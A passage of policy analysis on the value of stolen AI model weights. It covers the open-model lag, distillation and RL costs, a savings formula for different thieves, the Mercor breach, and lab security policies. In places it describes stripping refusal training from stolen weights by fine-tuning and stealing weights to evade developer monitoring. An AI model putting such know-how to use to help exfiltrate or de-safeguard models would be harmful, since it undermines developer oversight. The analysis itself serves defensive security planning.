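*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months, so the frontier was probably rising faster than usual then. An analyst who converts points into months should expect errors of about three months.

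The lag is longer for some kinds of work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, so someone who stole one could be further ahead of the open models than the published lag suggests.

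Open models can also serve as teachers, and their reasoning is visible. The American company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model itself but used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to start the model's SFT, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs in this way.

However, open models and distillation may not be independent routes. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's outputs to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If such outputs contributed a lot to open models, cutting off access to the outputs would make the free open models worse as well.

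### Running RL independently

A follower can learn most of the basic RL methods from public work. GRPO is public, Khatri and colleagues have published experiments that help with choosing training settings, and the Olmo 3 team released its data and code. Thousands of coding tasks built from GitHub are free. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes how to build a 35-billion-parameter agent for long tasks. Its developers connected tools, outside knowledge and checks on results in a single environment, and began with SFT on long examples from search, science, engineering and other fields.

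The leading labs keep their best environments, graders and data mixes private, along with their records of what failed, so a follower still has to experiment. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can learn from others' results.

The published costs of final runs are small. Nvidia's RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra cost about $280,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The figures given earlier were at least $534,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training and about $670,000 for Olmo 3.1 Think's. None of these models was at the frontier for long agent tasks by the end of 2026, and it is unknown how much newer open projects of that kind have spent.

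Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained from the open base model Kimi K2.5, gives a better idea of what strong agentic coding costs. If Kimi K2.5's pretraining took about 3e24 FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3's did, Cursor's own training took about 1.7e25 FLOP. That would cost up to $96 million if it was all RL at a utilization of 0.10. Buying 10,000 tasks at the prices given earlier would add $2 million to $20 million, and experiments would add more.

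Access to a strong model can reduce these costs even if the follower never trains on its answers directly. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks and solutions, test them, and judge the outputs of Zhipu's own models, and that Alibaba used Claude to help develop RL environments. An open model could do much of the same work.

### Whether copying is getting harder

Developers now hide their models' full reasoning, restrict access to their strongest models, and sell agents that work for hours. If these practices make post-training harder to copy, they raise the replacement cost and make stolen weights more valuable.

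Hidden reasoning seems to be the weakest of these obstacles. Lambert writes that outputs would be very hard to train on without the teacher's reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues tested this with an open teacher whose reasoning they could see. Students trained on actions and short summaries did at least as well as those trained on the full reasoning, with both student sizes and on both benchmarks, though the differences for the larger student were too small to matter.

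The two views are compatible if a student model's need for the teacher's reasoning depends on its starting point. The student models in Kopiczko and colleagues' work already knew how to reason and mainly had to learn how to act in a long task. A follower who starts with a base model would need the teacher's reasoning much more, but anyone can avoid that problem by starting with an open model that can already reason.

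Restricted access is a more serious obstacle, because a developer can't distill a model it can't query. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. It also reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because of the model's safeguards and turned to less protected models. To get skills protected in these ways, a follower has to pay for its own RL or wait for an open model to catch up.

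It is unclear how long that wait would be if developers restricted access to all their best models. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the setback would be only temporary, worst for independent laboratories and milder for big technology companies with their own data. If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, both the lag and the value of the weights would grow considerably.

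Long agent tasks probably make copying harder too. In the GPT-5.6 Luna experiment, the student recovered less on whole scenarios and software than on single errands, and open models are further behind in cyber than overall. But neither comparison isolates task length, because the student was small and developers may have put less work into cyber skills for open models.

Together, these obstacles add most to the value of a recent, restricted model that is good at long tasks. They add little to the value of a public model more than about seven months old, because a free model can usually do the same work.

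| Route | Cost | Time | Capability recovered | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | About $60,000 for a narrow reasoning skill; perhaps $1.5 million to $17 million for outputs on the scale of the reported campaigns | Hours or days to train on a small set; weeks or months to collect a large one | About 90% of R1's scores in mathematics and science; 36–61% of the gap on tool tasks, with a small student | Results with a large student; how much the reported copying helped |
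| Open-weight model | Nothing for the weights; about $36 an hour or more to run Kimi K3 | Days | The public frontier of about three months earlier, or six to seven months earlier in cyber | Distance behind unreleased models |
| Independent RL | $0.2 million to $0.7 million in chip time for older reasoning models; up to about $96 million for Composer 2.5; tasks and experiments extra | About a month for Olmo 3.1 Think; longer for a frontier model | Strong results in mathematics and coding | Spending by recent open agent projects; cost of matching the frontier across all fields |

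## Calculating what a thief saves with each kind of checkpoint

A stolen checkpoint is worth the money and time it saves the thief. Thieves differ greatly in what they would pay to rebuild post-training, so the same checkpoint can be very valuable to one and useless to another.

### The savings formula

The comparison needs three costs, all of them the thief's own:

- A is the replacement cost of the finished capability, meaning the cheapest way for this thief to reach it without any stolen weights.
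- u is the cost of putting stolen weights to use. It covers engineers, software that suits the thief's chips, and any effort to hide the theft.
- P is the thief's cheapest cost of post-training a stolen base to the level of the finished model.

A thief who takes the finished checkpoint pays u instead of A. One who takes the base pays P + u instead of A. The savings are therefore:

finished checkpoint = A − u

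base model = A − P − u, or nothing if that is negative

extra value of the finished checkpoint = the smaller of P and A − u

The third line is the first minus the second. As long as the base checkpoint saves something, this difference equals P. If P is so high that the base saves nothing, the difference is the finished checkpoint's whole saving, A − u. If u is higher than A, neither checkpoint is worth using.

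The developer's own spending isn't in the formula. It matters only if it produces a capability that is harder for the thief to reach.

The thief would have to pay to run the model however it obtained it, so ordinary running costs cancel out and don't belong in u. The value of A can't exceed the most the thief would pay for the capability, so a criminal group that would never spend $500 million on a model doesn't save that much by stealing one.

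The formula also leaves out the cost of the break-in, which reduces the value of both files by about the same amount.

### A worked example

The developer in the earlier two-stage example paid $112 million for pretraining and $281 million for RL. Adding an illustrative $100 million for data and environments brings post-training to $381 million, or 77 per cent of the $493 million total. Suppose u is $10 million.

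A thief with no shortcuts would pay what the developer paid, so A is $493 million and P is $381 million. Stealing the finished checkpoint saves the thief $483 million, and stealing the base checkpoint saves $102 million.

Now suppose the thief can do the post-training for $38 million, a tenth of the developer's cost. This is more optimistic than Epoch AI's guess that followers need several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The thief could then pretrain its own base for $112 million and post-train it for $38 million, so A falls from $493 million to $150 million. Leaving A at $493 million would overstate the saving from stealing the base, putting it at $445 million.

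Cheap post-training also lowers the cost of starting from an open base. Suppose the best open base is weaker than the stolen one and needs twice as much post-training to reach the same level. That post-training would cost $762 million at the developer's prices, so the thief would spend less by pretraining its own base. At a tenth of those prices, it would cost $76 million, about half the cost of pretraining a base and post-training it.

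| Thief's situation | A | P | Finished checkpoint saves | Base saves | Extra value of finished checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the developer's full cost | $493 million | $381 million | $483 million | $102 million | $381 million |
| Post-trains for a tenth, with no useful open base | $150 million | $38 million | $140 million | $102 million | $38 million |
| Post-trains for a tenth, with an open base that needs twice the post-training | $76 million | $38 million | $66 million | $28 million | $38 million |
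| Post-trains for a tenth, with an open base as good as the stolen one | $38 million | $38 million | $28 million | Nothing | $28 million |

The developer's post-training share is 77 per cent in every row, but the extra value of the finished checkpoint ranges from $28 million to $381 million.

A stolen base never saves more than the cost of a pretraining run. If pretraining costs K and an open base needs m times as much post-training as the stolen one, the stolen base saves the smaller of K and (m − 1) × P, minus u. If post-training costs the thief as much as it cost the developer, using the open base is cheaper than pretraining a new one only when it needs less than 1.3 times as much post-training as the stolen base. If post-training costs a tenth as much, that limit rises to 3.9 times. Even a fairly weak open base is therefore a good substitute for a stolen one when post-training is cheap.

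The example counts only final training runs, so P could exceed even the developer's full cost in the example. According to Denain and Wu, final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. A thief who repeated the $281 million RL run and needed experiments in the same proportion as MiniMax would spend about $1.2 billion on compute.

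Followers should need fewer experiments than the leader. MiniMax's higher percentage fits that expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

### Four kinds of thief

The following estimates use invented but plausible costs for four actors. They assume that nobody is willing to wait for a free open model to catch up.

| Actor | A | P | u | Finished checkpoint saves | Base saves |
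|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory with its own post-training | $182 million | $70 million | $10 million | $172 million | $102 million |
| State with chips but little expertise | $986 million | $762 million | $30 million | $956 million | $194 million |
| Group able only to run models | $2 million, the most it would pay | Out of reach | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| Firm with a good open base | $110 million | $90 million | $10 million | $100 million | $10 million |

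**The rival laboratory** already has environments, graders and experienced staff, so it pays mainly for the RL run. The $70 million is within the $40 million to $94 million that a three- to sevenfold saving would give. The base is worth 59 per cent as much as the finished checkpoint because it spares the laboratory a pretraining run. But if the laboratory has just pretrained an equally good base, A falls to $70 million, the finished checkpoint saves $60 million and the base saves nothing. A company with public customers would also risk lawsuits and lost business if anyone discovered the theft, and for some rivals that risk could make u higher than A.

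**The state** can afford the chips but would make expensive mistakes. The table assumes it would pay twice the developer's cost for each stage and three times as much as the laboratory to put the weights to use. To the state, the base checkpoint is worth only a fifth as much as the finished one. With too few capable engineers, it might fail to post-train the base at any price, which would make the base worthless to it.

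A state could lower P by hiring people or buying data. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese model developers as clients. Bought tasks wouldn't teach a state how to run large-scale RL, though they would help one that already knows how.

**The group able only to run models** gets nothing from a frontier base. It could fine-tune the base on free public data, but the result would probably be worse than an existing post-trained open model. The finished checkpoint works as soon as the group loads it. The saving looks tiny next to the others because the group has little money, and it is a very poor measure of the harm the group could do.

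**The firm with a good open base** resembles Cursor, whose own training for Composer 2.5 cost up to about $96 million in compute. A stolen base would make its RL somewhat more productive, a gain valued at $20 million in the table. Putting the weights to use costs $10 million, which leaves a saving of $10 million. The finished checkpoint saves ten times as much because it also replaces the RL.

For any actor, the base checkpoint is worth 1 − P / (A − u) times as much as the finished one. It is worth at least 90 per cent as much only if P is no more than a tenth of A − u. With a $112 million pretraining run and no useful open base, P would have to be below about $11 million. With a $1 billion pretraining run, it could be as high as $110 million. The base would therefore become more valuable relative to the finished checkpoint if developers made pretraining runs much larger while post-training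 stayed cheap to copy.

The base is almost useless to a thief who can't post-train it, and also to one who can get a similar base for free.

### Time, access and running costs

Money doesn't fully measure the value of a head start. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He calls this delay very substantial in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If six weeks matters that much to a leading developer, a thief who gains several months could value that time more than any saving in compute.

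Delay reduces the value of a stolen base model more than that of a finished checkpoint. Suppose a thief can start using a finished checkpoint in a week but needs 60 days to post-train a base model. By late 2026, the best open model was 93 days behind the public frontier. If the thief steals a newly released model, the finished checkpoint gives it an 86-day lead over open models, while the base model gives it only 33 days. If open models were 200 days behind, the leads would be 193 and 140 days.

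If a capability exists only in one company's unreleased model, a thief in a hurry may also have no legal way to get it soon enough, however much the thief spends. A is then the most the thief would pay to have the capability now.

That sum could be high for a model like OpenAI's Astra. *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A criminal group with the finished weights could use those skills immediately, whereas a group with only the base model would first have to train them into it or draw them out.

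For ordinary work on a released model, though, A may be very small. Anyone can rent the model by the token, so a company that wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to steal the weights. Theft matters more to someone who wants to avoid monitoring, modify the model, use it in ways the developer forbids, or keep using it after the developer cuts off access.

A finished checkpoint has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a criminal would have to undo that training. NTIA, an American government agency, notes that people can remove the safeguards from open models by fine-tuning them. The same should be possible with stolen weights, and the cost of that fine-tuning belongs in u.

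Running costs limit what a thief can do with either checkpoint. Renting the GPUs for one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 costs at least $315,000 a year. A thousand copies would need at least 18,000 GPUs and cost $315 million a year. A small group could therefore run a stolen frontier model, but not at a large company's scale. An unreliable base model costs more to use because the thief has to run it several times for each success.

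The value of both files falls as new models appear. Once an open model reaches the same level, A is close to zero. The base may hold its value longer if the thief is good at post-training and keeps improving it, as OpenAI reportedly did with the GPT-4o base.

### What the thief still lacks

Neither checkpoint comes with the environments, reward models or records of failed experiments, so when the original developer releases a better model, the thief has to steal again or pay for its own progress to keep up.

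*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, draws the same distinction between weights, which give a thief an immediately usable capability, and stolen know-how, which can improve several generations of models. It gives the hypothetical example of a thief who stole the methods of RL from human preferences before they became public. The thief would have had no model to run, but could have made every model it later trained much more useful.

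Know-how is also harder to secure than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are simple enough to pass on in a conversation. But a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them.

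They describe post-training insights as improving a base model "typically at a low cost". That is true of many methods, such as efficient fine-tuning, and it is why they worry that small teams could use such methods to strengthen public base models. But frontier post-training isn't necessarily cheap. GRPO can be written in a few lines of mathematics, but the RL run in the worked example costs $281 million.

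Stolen environments would be worth most when combined with a base model. In the first row of the worked example, they would save the thief up to $100 million, reducing P from $381 million to as little as $281 million. The thief could then reuse many of them on its next model, until the tasks became too easy for that model.

### The Mercor breach

Many of these assets are also held by the suppliers that make them, outside the developer's own security. In 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library for connecting applications to AI services. The code harvested login credentials. Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it, and *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists this as the first confirmed disclosure by a victim.

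Mercor did not confirm what the attackers took. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the breach may have exposed company and user data, and that Mercor had hired outside investigators. A hacking group claimed to have a large amount of Mercor's data. There were also unconfirmed reports that the breach had compromised customers' datasets. We therefore can't use this case to estimate how much any laboratory lost.

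It does show that a thief who wants post-training assets needn't break into a frontier laboratory. One supplier may hold material for several competing developers, and a flaw in widely used software can expose it. Meta seems to have taken the risk seriously, since it had not resumed its work with Mercor by July, according to 茄子. Mercor now owns Deeptune, so a future breach at Mercor could expose RL environments as well as expert-written tasks.

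A leak can cost the buyer more than it saves the thief, because the buyer loses the benefit of any premium it paid for exclusive tasks, while the thief saves only what similar tasks would have cost it.

### Using a post-trained checkpoint for further training

The formula assumes the thief wants the same capability as the developer. A thief who plans to train the model further may have different needs.

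A finished checkpoint is usually a good starting point for modest additions. DeepSeek built its later version of R1 from one, and Kopiczko and colleagues also started from finished checkpoints when they trained student models to use tools.

The finished checkpoint is less attractive if the thief wants to change the model substantially. RL can make a model lose solutions that its base sometimes found, so a new RL run has fewer successes to reinforce. Training on large amounts of new text can also weaken behaviour learned in post-training, so the thief may have to repeat some of that work. DeepSeek had both kinds of checkpoint for V3.1-Terminus and started V3.2 from the base.

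A capable laboratory that wants to apply its own post-training could value the base model more highly than the finished checkpoint. If that post-training would cost $70 million starting from the base and $90 million starting from the finished model, the base is worth $20 million more to that laboratory.

But the finished checkpoint can also help the laboratory train other models by writing tasks, grading answers and acting as a teacher. Because the laboratory has the weights, it can also distill from the teacher's full token probabilities. This should lower the cost of post-training its later base models, a benefit the formula doesn't count. A laboratory able to do large-scale RL would gain most from stealing both checkpoints.

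### How RAND and the laboratories value weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND (2024), is the best-known early attempt to explain why weights need protection. It treats them as the product of everything that goes into training, including compute, data and better algorithms. To indicate their value, it cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture and computing to run it, and RAND put the cost of that computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

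In the terms used here, RAND took A to be at least the developer's training cost and u to be small. Its explanation of why weights matter doesn't separate base models from post-trained ones, which was a reasonable simplification at the time. Suppose post-training accounted for $4 million of GPT-4's $78 million, and u was $1 million. The finished checkpoint would have saved a thief $77 million and the base $73 million, or 95 per cent as much. Security staff also talked about the weights as a single object. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief describes spending almost half his time protecting "that one file".

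Anthropic and OpenAI now base their protections mainly on what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry take precautions against opportunistic theft of models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds, it recommends security roughly in line with the fourth of RAND's five levels.

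The recommended security also depends on the attacker, because Anthropic wants developers to defend against the strongest plausible thieves who aren't part of a credible safety regime. This fits the formula, in which a checkpoint's value depends on who steals it. But Anthropic's thresholds refer to AI systems in general and don't treat base models separately.

OpenAI divides models in other ways. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets, and describes encryption, monitoring and access controls for unreleased weights. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets different safeguards for models in research, in use by staff and on sale. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the most serious capability threshold, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. This requirement would cover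 a checkpoint that reached this threshold in the middle of an RL run.

A capability threshold is a sensible basis for protecting finished checkpoints, but it could miss a dangerous base model. A base model follows instructions badly, so it may score below a threshold that it would pass after a few weeks of post-training. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a single set of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A more direct approach would be to estimate how capable the most likely thieves could make the base model with the post-training they can afford, and to protect it accordingly.

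Amodei's announcement suggests that Anthropic cares about security even at this early stage. The company delayed pretraining mainly to improve the next model's weight security and alignment. If it valued only finished checkpoints, it could have started pretraining and improved security before RL began.

### Which checkpoints need the most protection

The newest finished checkpoints need the strongest protection, especially those of restricted or unreleased models that are good at long tasks. Almost any thief can use them, and no open model offers the same capability. Small finished models also need protection because, although they are less capable, a thief can copy them faster and run them on fewer chips.

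Checkpoints from late in an RL run should get nearly the same protection. In the earlier example of an S-shaped curve, a thief who took the checkpoint saved after a tenth of the RL compute would get more than 90 per cent of the gain from the whole run. Specialist models that a developer trains as teachers should also get this protection if they have dangerous skills.

A new frontier base model needs strong protection against laboratories and states that can post-train it. Protection matters less if the likely thieves can only run models, but a developer rarely knows in advance who will attack, and one thief can sell the file to another. Storing the base model separately from the environments and training code is also sensible, because a capable thief with all three could repeat much of the post-training.

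Older checkpoints can have weaker protection once an open model matches them in every skill that matters. Age alone isn't a good enough reason, because a model with unusual cyber or biological skills may still be valuable to a thief long after open models have overtaken it at everyday coding.
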